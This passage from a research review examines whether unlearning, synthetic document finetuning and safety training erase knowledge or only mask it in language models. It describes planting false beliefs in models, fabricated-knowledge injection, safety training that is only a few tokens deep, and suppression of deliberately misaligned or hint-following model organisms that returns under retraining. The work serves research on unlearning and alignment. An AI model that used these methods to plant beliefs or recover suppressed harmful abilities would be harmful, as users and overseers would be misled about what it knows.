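For the invented birth years, the rate was high with RMU but below 35% with the other two methods. These low rates are close to what full removal would produce. A model that had never learned the birth years got up to 31.2% of V right after retraining on T. If the original model scored 95%, that would be a recovery rate of 31.2/95, or about 33%.

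Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from a short fine-tuning phase is more superficial and so easier to remove. Zheng and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since the facts that came back were about invented people the model had learned about in pre-training. Experiments that teach a fact by fine-tuning and then contradict it may therefore overstate how easily training removes older knowledge.

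To check that their test could detect hidden facts, Deeb and Roger built a model in which they knew where the facts were. They taught it birth years by training only the lower half of its layers, then unlearned those years by changing only the upper half. Unlearning reduced accuracy to 35%, and retraining on T raised accuracy on V to 83%. They warn that the test could still fail if a model stored each hidden fact in a different place.

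### Neurons that work against the old answer

A recovery test can show that something survived without showing what had hidden it. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for the cause by measuring how much each neuron contributed to the old answer before and after unlearning. In this study a neuron is a single entry in a layer's internal vectors. Its contribution is

A = h × ∂P/∂h

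where h is the neuron's activity and P is the probability of the old answer. If h is 2 and P falls by 0.05 for each unit of extra activity, the contribution is −0.1, so the neuron works against the answer.

If unlearning removed a fact, neurons' positive contributions to it should shrink. Yang and colleagues found that negative contributions usually grew by more than positive ones fell. They call the neurons responsible "spurious unlearning neurons". A neuron's contribution is measured by how the output would respond to a small change in its activity, so it is only a rough guide to where the fact is stored.

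Retraining supported their interpretation. They used six methods to unlearn facts about celebrities in Llama 3.2 3B until the model got none of the tested questions right. After being retrained on a tenth of the forgotten facts, the model answered between 18% and 68% of the others correctly. Training on 1,000 examples of ordinary instructions unrelated to the celebrities also raised accuracy, to between 14% and 33%.

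Yang and colleagues then added a penalty that discouraged negative contributions from growing. With this penalty, retraining on a tenth of the facts restored only 15% of the others in Llama and 5% in Qwen2.5 3B. However, by their figures, random guessing would be right 33% of the time. A model that had lost the facts should score higher than these models did just by guessing, so the low scores may mean that the models were still avoiding the right answers.

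### Sentence form and topic

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (February 2026), Yoon, Hong and colleagues argued that when harmless retraining brings back lost knowledge, the form of the new sentences matters more than their topic. The common explanation is that the new text covers a related topic. The main evidence for that explanation came from a benchmark called BLUR, which compared retraining sets of different sizes, so some models received more training than others. When Yoon and colleagues equalised the number of steps and recorded the best result at any step, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In one case, meaningless filler text restored knowledge of Harry Potter about as well as text about Harry Potter did.

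They then separated form from topic. They taught Llama 2 7B about the TOFU authors, unlearned ten of them, and asked for those authors' full names. One retraining set had other questions about the same authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The other asked for the full names of different authors. Yoon and colleagues measured similarity of form as

similarity = 1 − (single-character edits needed) / (length of the longer text)

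The average similarity was 0.45 for the questions about other authors' names and 0.23 for the questions on the same topic. A similarity of 0.45 means, for example, that it takes 110 edits to turn one 200-character question into another.

Retraining on the set with similar sentences consistently restored more names. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the unwanted text, retraining on the same topic restored no names, but retraining on names of other authors restored some within a few steps.

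This seems to have happened because unlearning suppressed the standard wording, "The full name of the author is", more than the name itself. Yoon and colleagues found that the loss rose faster on the wording than on the name. Retraining on similar sentences restored the wording, and the model then produced the old name again.

A positive result still shows that the name was stored, since nobody could infer it from the names of other authors. But a negative result is now weaker evidence that the name was not stored. The model failed to produce the missing names even though the questions on the same topic contained them, though not as answers, and a test with similar sentences showed that it had kept them.

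Deeb and Roger gave T and V the same multiple-choice format, which may be one reason their test worked so well. Format mattered in Feng and colleagues' experiments, where a learned prompt restored an unlearned model to nearly its original accuracy when the model only had to choose a letter, but barely helped when it had to write out the answer.

Yoon and colleagues also had the model unlearn the authors using many different wordings of each question, which spread the suppression more evenly between the wording and the name. After 50 steps, retraining on other authors' names no longer restored anything. Training may have removed the names, or it may have masked them in a way that no single sentence form could undo.

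### A model that never learned the fact

Retraining can raise a test score even if the model never knew the answers. Feng and colleagues showed this with Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed. They trained it on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors, and its accuracy on questions about other invented authors rose substantially. The questions must have contained patterns that helped the model guess.

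False training text can have the same effect. When O'Brien and colleagues trained models on documents with deliberately wrong biology, accuracy on the real questions often went up. They suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with the subject and so better at using clues in the answer options.

The most important control is therefore a model that never learned the facts and then receives the same retraining. Suppose a model answers 90% of the questions correctly before unlearning, 30% afterwards, and 75% after retraining. A never-taught model reaches 40% after the same retraining. The share of the original advantage that came back is

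recovered share = (75 − 40) / (90 − 40) = 35/50 = 70%

Without the control, the calculation would be (75 − 30) / (90 − 30), or 75%. Deeb and Roger's ratio would be 75/90, or 83%, if retraining left the original model at 90%. If the never-taught model had also reached 75%, the recovered share would be zero, even though the unlearned model had improved by 45 percentage points.

The 70% figure is also imprecise. Deeb and Roger had 314 test questions over two runs, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 59% to 81%. The figure also doesn't mean that exactly 70% of the facts survived. Retraining may have failed to recover some facts that did survive, or the model may have kept a partial trace of every fact.

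When training has contradicted a fact, the control model should receive the contradictory training too. To test whether a model still stores "Berlin" after learning that the capital of Germany is Paris, researchers would teach "Paris" to a model that never learned "Berlin", then run the same recovery test on both. Without this control, they could not rule out that the first model learned "Berlin" from the contradictory documents, which may have mentioned it, as the cake documents may have mentioned 350 °F.

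Such a control is rarely available for the facts that matter most. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* notes that retraining a large modern model without chosen data is not feasible, so researchers rely on substitutes. Building the control takes little compute if the facts are invented or the model is small, but invented facts that a model has only just learned may be easier to erase, as the birth years seem to have been.

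### Filtering the data before pre-training

O'Brien and colleagues made the comparison at a larger scale. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first removed documents likely to contain dangerous biology. The stricter filter dropped any document with at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training set. A gentler filter sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier, which could put harmless ones back. Neither filter noticeably reduced the models' abilities in other subjects.

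The filtered models scored about as well as random guessing when they rated each answer separately. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of related scientific text. Circuit breaking, an unlearning method applied to models that had already learned the material, failed much sooner. Training on Wikipedia articles quickly weakened circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged, as would be expected if circuit breaking had hidden knowledge that filtering had kept out. The filtered models could still use the same information when it appeared in the prompt.

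Even a model that never learned the material resists retraining only up to a point. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retested a range of unlearning methods and counted the training steps each model needed to reach 60% on WMDP-Bio. At the largest step size they tried, unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B typically needed 20 to 70 steps, while one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models needed 126. The filtered model took longer despite starting from a higher score (41%, compared with 20% to 34%), which suggests that the unlearned models had kept much of the knowledge. But the models also differed in their original training, which may account for some of the difference.

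The same experiments show that a short test can easily mislead. With the smallest step size, most of the unlearned models had not reached 60% after 510 steps. One of them had risen only from 29% to 31%, but it reached 60% within about 130 steps under the other settings.

### Distilling into a fresh model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce another model's output probabilities. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used it in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* to test whether a model that behaves as if it never learned something has lost it. They trained a model of 100 million weights on English and Korean, and a second on English alone. They then trained two students to match the English-only model on text in both languages. One student started as a copy of the bilingual model and the other with random weights.

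Both students came to match the English-only model almost perfectly. When the researchers then trained the models on Korean, the formerly bilingual student learned it much faster than the English-only model. The student that had started from random weights learned it at nearly the same speed as the English-only model. The results were similar when the lost ability was multiplication and division.

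The two students gave the same outputs, so the difference must have come from the weights. This is a problem for definitions of unlearning based on output. The survey *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) defines the ideal result as output that matches that of a model retrained without the data. Lee and colleagues' first student came very close to that standard but still retained much of its Korean. The survey also groups methods by whether they aim to remove knowledge or only to suppress it, and it places training on incorrect answers among the methods that aim to suppress it.

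Distillation also helped when the teacher was a model that had gone through ordinary unlearning. A fresh student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so it has little opportunity to pick up knowledge that those outputs no longer show. To save computing time, Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it, instead of starting from random weights:

θ_damaged = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

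N is random noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the old model's weights to replace, from none at 0 to all at 1. The researchers then trained the damaged model to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs. Higher values of α made relearning slower. The strongest setting was about as resistant to relearning as a model trained on filtered data, and took 60% to 80% of the computing needed to train that model.

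The results were less clear for Gemma 2 2B, a released model. With an α of 0.25, it relearned WMDP material more slowly, but its score on a general knowledge test fell by about 5%. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to the short repair phase, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original pre-training. Korean and multiplication are broad abilities, so the experiments also do not show how distillation would affect a single contradicted fact.

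### Resistance without removal

Developers of newer methods often report that their models resist retraining, but a method can cause this by making the model harder to train instead of removing knowledge. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) measures success by the delay in relearning. Its theory counts both how poorly the model does on the forgotten data and how hard those data are to learn by gradient descent. A model could therefore score well because it is slow to train.

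In an extreme case, Rosati and colleagues enlarged certain components of a model's weights and added layers that cancelled the effect on the output. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio changed by at most 0.1 percentage points, but when they enlarged the components enough, ordinary retraining failed at every step size they tried. A retraining test would have shown no recovery even though the model's knowledge was unchanged. They also proved that someone with enough expertise and computing power can undo this kind of protection against retraining.

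Other methods have passed milder tests. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025) insert matrices that remove directions linked to an unwanted topic from the model's internal vectors (*Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*). *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares its method with full retraining and other unlearning methods.

| Source | Model | Retraining used as a test | Result |
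|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B | A tenth of the forgotten facts | 15% and 5% of the other facts right |
| Yoon and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Names of other authors | No forgotten names returned after 50 unlearning steps |
| Wu and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Five passes through questions on related biology | 38% right, compared with at least 51% for other methods |
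| *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* | Llama 2 | The forgotten facts themselves | Slower relearning than with three other methods, but less resistance than full retraining gives |

These tests are hard to compare because they differ in length and in how much of the answer the retraining supplied. The last test gave the model every answer, so some relearning was certain. But the gap between that model and a retrained model suggests that some of the old knowledge remained.

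Knowledge can also start to return without any retraining on similar facts. When Wu and colleagues used gradient ascent to unlearn biology in Llama 2, accuracy on biology questions fell from 64% to 36%. They then unlearned chemistry and physics the same way, and biology accuracy rose to 41% and then 45%. Neither step supplied any biology answers, so unlearning biology had probably masked part of what the model knew.

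## Whether the kind of false information decides how deep the change goes

False claims range from a wrong election result to a new law of gravity, and models absorb some better than others. Slocum and colleagues, who trained models on the false claim that cakes should be baked at 450 °F, published the most thorough study of this difference in October 2025. They implanted 24 false claims, sorted into four grades of plausibility, in the chat model Llama 3.3 70B and tested how far each claim behaved like knowledge from pre-training.

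| Grade | Claims | Example | What the claim contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the model's training data ends | 5 | President Trump dropped the April 2025 tariff plan within days | Nothing the model has learned |
| Before the data ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in August 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | 5 | Children dream only in black and white until age 3 or 4 | Specialist knowledge |
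| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic science, history or everyday knowledge |

The cake claim is one of the egregious ones. Claims about events after the training data ends are not direct contradictions, because the model never learned what really happened.

### Three ways to implant a claim

For each claim, the researchers started from a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim was true, including background, evidence and consequences. They then tried three methods.

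- **Prompting.** Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, which are standing instructions at the start of a conversation. The researchers used the most convincing one. The weights stayed the same.
- **AlphaEdit.** This knowledge-editing method builds on MEMIT and tries to avoid directions in the weights that ordinary text relies on. The researchers split each description into single-sentence facts and edited them in together.
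- **Synthetic document finetuning (SDF).** A language model invented types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then wrote and revised 40,000 documents that treated the claim as true. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned the model with LoRA, using the same next-token loss as pre-training.

The generated documents, which cost about $80 to produce, averaged about 500 tokens each and totalled 20 million tokens per claim. SDF therefore contradicts a fact far more often and in far more settings than an edit or a list of question-and-answer pairs.

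### Use in related tasks

A model that has fully taken in the cake claim should use 450 °F even when nobody asks for a baking temperature. Slocum and colleagues asked about safety rules in commercial bakery kitchens, for example, and had the model estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth. After discarding unclear answers, they calculated

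belief rate = false-claim answers / (false-claim answers + true answers)

The rate leaves out unclear answers, so if 60 answers out of 100 fit the false claim, 20 fit the truth and 20 are unclear, it is 60/80, or 75%. The rate can therefore be high even when many answers are unclear. On direct questions about events after its training data ended, the original model declined to answer about half the time and the fine-tuned models about 20% of the time.

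Prompting and SDF both led models to use the false claims at high rates in practical tasks, except when the claims were egregious. Both also affected reasoning several steps away from the claim. For instance, a model given the false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. AlphaEdit mostly failed on these tests, often implanting one aspect of a claim without the rest.

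The SDF documents were all in English, but the models gave the false answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Unlearning, by contrast, often fails to carry over between languages.

The variety of the documents seems to explain much of this. Making the documents more varied while keeping their number at 40,000 hardly changed the models' answers to direct questions, but it greatly increased their use of the claim in related tasks. O'Neill and colleagues also found that varied examples helped models apply new facts.

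### Resistance to challenge

The researchers tested whether the models would keep asserting a claim under pressure by telling them that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In the Kansas case, 59% of voters had rejected the amendment, but the documents reported that it had passed by 52% to 48%. The SDF model still answered that it had passed, while the prompted and AlphaEdit models answered that voters had defeated it.

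Across the 24 claims, this instruction lowered the belief rate only slightly after SDF but substantially after prompting. When a second language model argued against the claim for four turns, SDF models usually defended it, while prompted models often gave it up.

Egregiously false claims were less robust. The model trained on the false law of gravity used an inverse-cube formula to solve physics problems, but it identified the formula as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

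Slocum and colleagues then tested whether longer reasoning would bring back the truth. They implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers, and tried four ways of making it think harder:

- asking for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps of thought
- asking for increasingly rigorous analysis
- telling it to think aloud for anything from five seconds to a full working day
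- forcing it to use an exact number of reasoning tokens.

None of these consistently lowered the belief rate at lengths of up to 1,200 tokens, beyond which the model only repeated itself. The model switched between accepting and rejecting the claim while reasoning in at most 10% of cases, usually towards the truth for egregious claims and towards the falsehood for more plausible ones. The researchers suggest that current training does little to make models question their own factual assumptions. If so, the result may reflect how models reason as much as how strongly the claim was implanted.

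The SDF models did often return to the truth when challenged with a simulated web search result that described it in detail. But the original model was about as easy to sway with a search result that supported the falsehood, so this mainly shows how much models rely on text in the prompt.

### Likeness to true statements inside the model

For the third measure, Slocum and colleagues trained a linear probe on 200 true and false statements about unrelated topics, such as whether a named airline was a company. They applied it to multiple-choice answers about the implanted claims and counted a success only if the probe labelled the false answer true and the true answer false. Both prompting and SDF often produced this reversal, except for the most egregious claims.

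A stricter test trained the probe directly on implanted claims. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 more topics that they had not trained it on. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. The probe could use any direction in the model's activity that separated implanted falsehoods from true statements.

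This probe caught most of the false claims. After SDF, it missed every false claim about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The other implanted falsehoods still differed from true statements in a way a simple classifier could detect.

A probe can detect a difference even if the model does not represent the claim as false. The researchers found that the probe relied partly on features for false statements and hypothetical scenarios, but also on one that distinguishes normal things from unusual ones. The generated documents often called their claims surprising, and the probe may have detected that. A probe could also miss a false claim partly because training has made the probe less reliable. *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that training on false facts makes true and false statements in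 general harder to separate with a linear probe. Slocum and colleagues guarded against this by checking that their probe still worked on topics it had not seen.

### Why plausible claims go deeper

The best predictor of success was the probability that the original model assigned to the false answer. Before any training, Slocum and colleagues gave the model two-option questions about each claim and averaged the log-probability of the false option. This average accounted for about 60% of the variation among the 24 claims on most measures. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted success much less well.

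Less plausible claims also needed more training. Models usually began to adopt a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, but belief in egregious claims kept rising with more. For one of them, a falsehood about comments in computer code, the belief rate was 80% after training on 40,000 different documents, but 50% after the same number of steps on 2,000 repeated documents.

The linear memory, in which training on one key also moves the output for overlapping keys, suggests a possible reason. Suppose SDF raises the new answer's score by 10 relative to the old answer's on prompts that resemble the documents. If a request to criticise a text overlaps with those prompts by 0.6, the shift there is 6. The new answer would then overtake an old answer that led by 4, but not one that led by 8. The model would therefore give the new answer to familiar kinds of question and the old answer to others, as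 it did with the inverse-cube law. Slocum and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The depth of the change may also depend on how closely the false claim is connected to other facts. The inverse-square law of gravity fits with what a model has learned about orbits, tides and spacecraft. Training on documents about an inverse-cube law leaves most of that knowledge in place, and the false law fails when the model checks it against that knowledge. A false claim about how Kansas voted in August 2022 would conflict with very little else the model has learned.

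How reliable the documents seemed made little difference. Attributing a claim to real, invented or unnamed experts had no clear effect, and even a warning at the top of every document that its contents were false weakened only the egregious claims. But when the researchers trained the model on conversations whose system prompt told it to pretend that the claim was true, the model stopped making the claim once they removed that prompt. It had learned to give the false answer with the prompt and still gave the true one without it. This is close to Kotha and colleagues' idea that fine-tuning can change which task a model infers from a prompt.

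### How surprising facts last and spread

A false fact that contradicts common knowledge can outlast one that does not. In an early experiment, Sun, Miller and colleagues (*Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, 2024) inserted made-up paragraphs into the training of PaLM-8B, a Google model, while it learned to follow instructions. One paragraph dated the arrival of mammals to 79 million years ago. After training on 200 differently worded versions, the model could still predict some of the false keywords 10,000 steps later, with no further exposure to the paragraph. Even ten versions left a lasting trace. The model forgot sensible paragraphs with the same keywords much faster, as it did paragraphs whose words were in random order.

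The changes to the weights help explain why the false facts lasted. The update from the false paragraphs and the update from the instruction training had a cosine similarity of about 0.003, which means they were almost at right angles, so the later training did little to undo the false facts. The facts also depended on relatively few weights. Cancelling the largest 20% of the changes from the false paragraphs erased the keywords, while cancelling the smallest 90% did not.

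These experiments tracked only the new fact, so they do not show whether the old one would have returned if the new one had faded. The instruction training also did not contradict either fact.

The same model also began to use "79" in unrelated answers, such as how fast mammals run. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It*, studied this spread, which they call priming, with 1,320 short texts built around 12 keywords. One text linked joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model sometimes described sand, polluted water or human skin as vermilion. They measured the effect as

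priming = average of P_after(keyword) / P_before(keyword)

where the average runs over unrelated prompts on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is". If training raises the probability of "vermilion" after such a prompt from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100.

The keyword's probability in the new text before training was the best predictor of how far the keyword spread afterwards, an effect called priming. Priming was usually clear when that probability was below about one in a thousand, and there was very little above that. This held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. Two remedies reduced priming by 50% to 95% while the models still learned the text. One adds intermediate wording that makes the keyword less surprising, and the other discards the largest weight changes.

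Improbable content spread furthest in these experiments but was least firmly learned in those on SDF. Both findings can be true because spread and depth are different things. Making a very unlikely word likely takes a large change to the weights, and some of that change affects neighbouring prompts. The model can still give the old answer wherever that answer was initially more probable than the new one by a large enough margin. The experiments also differ greatly in scale, since these trained a model on each short text only 20 to 40 times.

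SDF has a similar side effect. When trained without the web pages and the short tag that the final method puts before each document, models brought up the implanted topic where it did not belong. One model trained on a false claim about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy. The tag helps because the model learns to raise the topic after the tag instead of everywhere.

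The training also leaves traces in a model's internal activity. Slocum and colleagues subtracted the original model's average activity from the fine-tuned model's on ordinary web text, and the difference corresponded to words about the implanted claim. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that using fewer documents, or mixing in more unrelated text, weakens these traces but also affects how strongly the model adopts the claim. SDF therefore adds something that is active even on text unrelated to the contradicted fact, which would be compatible with either masking or overwriting the fact itself.

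### Deep belief and the old fact

None of the three measures directly tests whether the old fact is gone. Prompting shows this most clearly because it leaves the weights unchanged, yet prompted models used false claims in related tasks, and standard probes labelled those claims true and the real facts false. A model can therefore pass two of the three measures with the old fact intact in its weights.

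A LessWrong post, *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, had raised a similar objection to an earlier Anthropic study of SDF. The post argues that a false sentence in the system prompt does not create a belief in any sense that matters, so a measure on which prompting scores well must be faulty. The objection is to the measure, not to SDF itself. In the post's own experiment, training Llama 3.3 70B on 10,000 documents claiming that honey spoils quickly gave results fairly close to those of the original study for egregious claims.

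Resistance to challenge partly addresses this objection, because prompted models were much worse at resisting challenges. But a challenge is only another prompt, so a model that resists it may still store the old fact.

A return to the truth on egregious claims is also ambiguous evidence that a model kept its original knowledge. A model that rejects the inverse-cube law after thinking about planetary orbits may have recalled the inverse-square law or worked it out from other physics. So claims against basic science could look brittle even if training had erased the original link. A model has little to reason from about the Kansas vote, so a return to the true result would be better evidence that it had kept it. But models rarely returned to the true result for claims of that kind.

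Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue more generally that nobody can take for granted that SDF has given a model a belief, because checking whether it worked involves the same uncertain methods as checking what any other model believes. The model might also be playing a character who holds the belief. This is a problem for researchers who had hoped to use SDF to give a model a known belief and then study how it lies about it.

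Slocum and colleagues have some evidence that models trained by synthetic document finetuning (SDF) are not just role-playing belief in a false claim. A model without this training that was told to pretend the claim was true gave it up far more readily than an SDF model when told to examine its beliefs. It also gave the claim up more readily than the SDF model when a false answer would cause real harm, at least for subtle claims and claims about events before the training data ended.

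The word "belief" is also ambiguous here. Smith and colleagues treat a belief as whatever best predicts a model's behaviour. By that standard, a model could firmly believe that the Kansas amendment passed while its weights still held the true result. Depth of belief measures how fully the new claim controls the model's behaviour, and training could produce a deep belief either by removing the earlier knowledge or by strongly masking it.

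### Making a model believe its prompt

A newer experiment shows that even internal evidence can reveal little about the old fact. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to treat any claim placed in a special tag in its prompt as its own knowledge. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on generated documents about many false claims, with the relevant claim in the tag before each document, then tested it on claims that were not in the training data.

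An answer counted as belief only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, the belief rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000, a gain of about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of claims. On some questions about a claim's consequences, the trained model's rate came close to that of SDF models trained on one claim each. It abandoned claims more easily than those models did when a user pushed back, and egregious claims were again among the hardest to instil. A larger model, with 27 billion weights, acted on the claims about 90% of the time but did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases.

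To look inside the model, they used a Jacobian lens, which converts activity in the middle layers into token scores:

scores = U · norm(Jℓhℓ)

Here hℓ is the residual-stream vector at layer ℓ, Jℓ is a matrix that estimates how that vector affects the final layer, norm is the model's final rescaling, and U is its output matrix. The researchers counted how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared among the results. Many appeared when the original model processed a false claim. Hardly any appeared when the trained model processed a claim in the tag, much like when an SDF model processed the claim it was trained on.

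Yet no training document had contradicted the true versions of these test claims, and without a tag in the prompt the model asserted falsehoods no more often than the original model did. So the true facts were almost certainly still in the weights, even though the lens showed no sign of doubt. A similar lens result after ordinary SDF is therefore not evidence that the old fact is gone. The lens search also covered words about falsity but not the old answer, so it could have missed a competing "Ottawa" while the model was treating New York as the capital of Canada.

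Sutradhar and Roger also found that ordinary SDF can damage knowledge beyond its target, making a model less able to tell real things from fictional ones. They asked models whether 24 real and 24 fictional people, places and things were real or fictional, and compared the average probability of "real" for each group. SDF on a single claim narrowed the gap between the two averages, while the model trained with the tag kept most of it.

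### How quickly the truth returns

A more direct test of what SDF leaves behind would train the model on the true Kansas result and check whether it learns the result faster than a model that never knew it. Nobody seems to have published such a test for SDF. Slocum and colleagues challenged their models in many ways but did not retrain them on the truth.

The closest evidence comes from Deeb and Roger, who trained a model on several wrong answers for each real fact and then recovered the facts. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) instead repeats one consistent story across thousands of documents, which could hide the old fact more deeply or change enough of the weights behind it to remove it.

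## Whether behaviours are displaced in the same way as facts

Correcting a fact usually changes only a word or two, such as "Paris" in place of "Berlin". But a behaviour can extend over hundreds of tokens and appear on many kinds of prompt, so training can change one part of it and leave the rest. For example, a model might begin its replies differently but continue in the old way if it gets past the opening. Early work on fine-tuning suggested something similar, that it made a small change on top of an ability and left the ability itself almost intact.

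### A thin layer over an old ability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, worked with small transformers whose abilities they knew exactly. One kind could count how often a certain letter appeared in a string. The researchers fine-tuned it to count a different letter, using strings in which the second count always exceeded the first by the same number, q. The model could get every training example right by keeping its old ability, f, and adding a small step at the end, g:

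g(f(x)) = f(x) + q

Jain and colleagues call such a step a wrapper. When they switched off a few weights, the model often went back to its old task, and a linear probe could still read the old answers from its internal vectors. When fine-tuning seemed to have deleted an ability, brief training on some of the old data restored it. The design favoured this result because the fixed difference between the two counts made a wrapper the easiest solution. But abilities also returned quickly in language models trained on simple stories.

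Safety training can also be thin in the sense that it mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared chat models with their base models, token by token, on harmful answers. The predictions differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. Starting with a refusal can prevent most harmful replies even in a model without safety training. When the researchers started replies from the base version of Llama 2 7B with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 69% to 2%.

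Training can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than how its replies begin. The usual training data does not teach a model to stop partway through a harmful answer, because people who write example refusals do not begin them with half of one. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own replies, does not teach this either if the model always opens with a refusal. Qi and colleagues therefore added examples that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, which made the model more robust.

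Safety training does not have to be this shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total as the standard method did, with a similar gain between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a simple classifier can detect harmful content from a model's internal vectors deep into a reply, most clearly at the special tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. Models therefore seem to keep detecting harm well after they have stopped acting on it, much as a model can store a fact without stating it.

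### Suppressing two known faults

In November 2026, He and colleagues tested how well different kinds of training suppress a fault and how long the suppression lasts. They used the two model organisms already described, one that follows planted hints and one that became broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. Each suppression method started from the faulty model:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains on good answers. For the hint-follower, these were 1,000 questions with a misleading hint, followed by sound reasoning and the right answer.
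- **Gradient ascent** raises the loss on the bad answers while keeping it low on normal ones.
- **GRPO** is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely.
- **Prefix-SFT** cuts a bad answer off partway, adds a fixed sentence of regret and a good answer, and trains only on the added text.
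- **PEARL**, the researchers' own method, is GRPO with some of the answers already begun badly.

For the model trained on insecure code, the good answers were replies to 500 general safety questions, written by Claude Opus 4.6.

For the hint-follower, the researchers asked 200 new questions with and without a misleading hint and calculated

exploit rate = (right answers that the hint changed to the planted one) / (right answers without the hint)

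For the other model, they collected 800 replies to eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had a language model judge how many were misaligned. They then trained the suppressed models further, either on the data that had caused the fault or on unrelated reasoning problems. The table shows the results for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 20 billion weights.

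| Suppression method | Exploit rate after suppression | After 2,000 hint-following examples | After 6,000 unrelated examples | Misaligned replies after suppression | After 18,000 insecure-code examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 35.5% | 11.1% | 3.8% | 14.8% |
| Prefix-SFT | 8.4% | 35.4% | not reported | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 36.3% | 12.4% | 3.2% | 6.3% |
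| PEARL | 2.0% | 21.8% | 4.1% | 1.0% | 1.7% |

For misaligned replies, GRPO and PEARL started with a short round of supervised fine-tuning.

Before suppression, the exploit rate was 70.3% and the misalignment rate was 29.5%. Every method in the table removed most of the unwanted behaviour at first, except gradient ascent on hint-following, which left an exploit rate of 44.7%. In a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gradient ascent lowered the exploit rate to 0.6%, but only by breaking the model, which then answered fewer than 1% of the hinted questions correctly. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the rate in the same model from 71.9% to 3.9%, and PEARL lowered it to 1.6%, with accuracy close to 50% in both cases.

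Methods that suppressed misaligned behaviour about equally well could differ greatly in how long the suppression lasted. Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO left similar rates of misaligned replies, 3.8% and 3.2%, but after further training on insecure code the rates rose to 14.8% and 6.3% respectively. A developer who tested the models only after suppression would have had little reason to prefer either method.

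Unrelated reasoning training roughly doubled hint-following in GPT-OSS-20B but did not bring back broad misalignment. In the supervised fine-tuned model, misalignment fell from 3.6% to 0.9%. Before it was trained to have either fault, GPT-OSS-20B already had an exploit rate of 26.1%, while only about 1.5% of its replies were misaligned. The reasoning training may have moved the models back towards this original behaviour. If so, the rise in hint-following had little to do with the deliberately trained fault, though none of the rates after unrelated training came near 26%.

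### Why practising recovery lasts longer

PEARL's advantage becomes clearer if a bad answer has two parts:

P(bad answer) = P(bad beginning) × P(bad ending | bad beginning)

Suppose a faulty model begins 80% of its answers badly and finishes 90% of those badly, so 72% of its answers are bad. If suppression only lowers the rate of bad openings to 5%, the share of bad answers falls to 4.5%, and suppression appears to have worked. But the model still finishes 90% of badly begun answers badly, so if later training raises the rate of bad openings to 40%, the share of bad answers returns to 36%. If suppression had also cut the rate of bad endings to 50%, that share would be 20%. Further training on complete bad answers can raise both rates, but it has more to undo if suppression lowered both.

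Ordinary reinforcement learning rarely reaches the second number, for a reason visible in how GRPO scores answers. Each answer gets a reward r, and training adjusts its probability in proportion to

A = (r − μ) / σ

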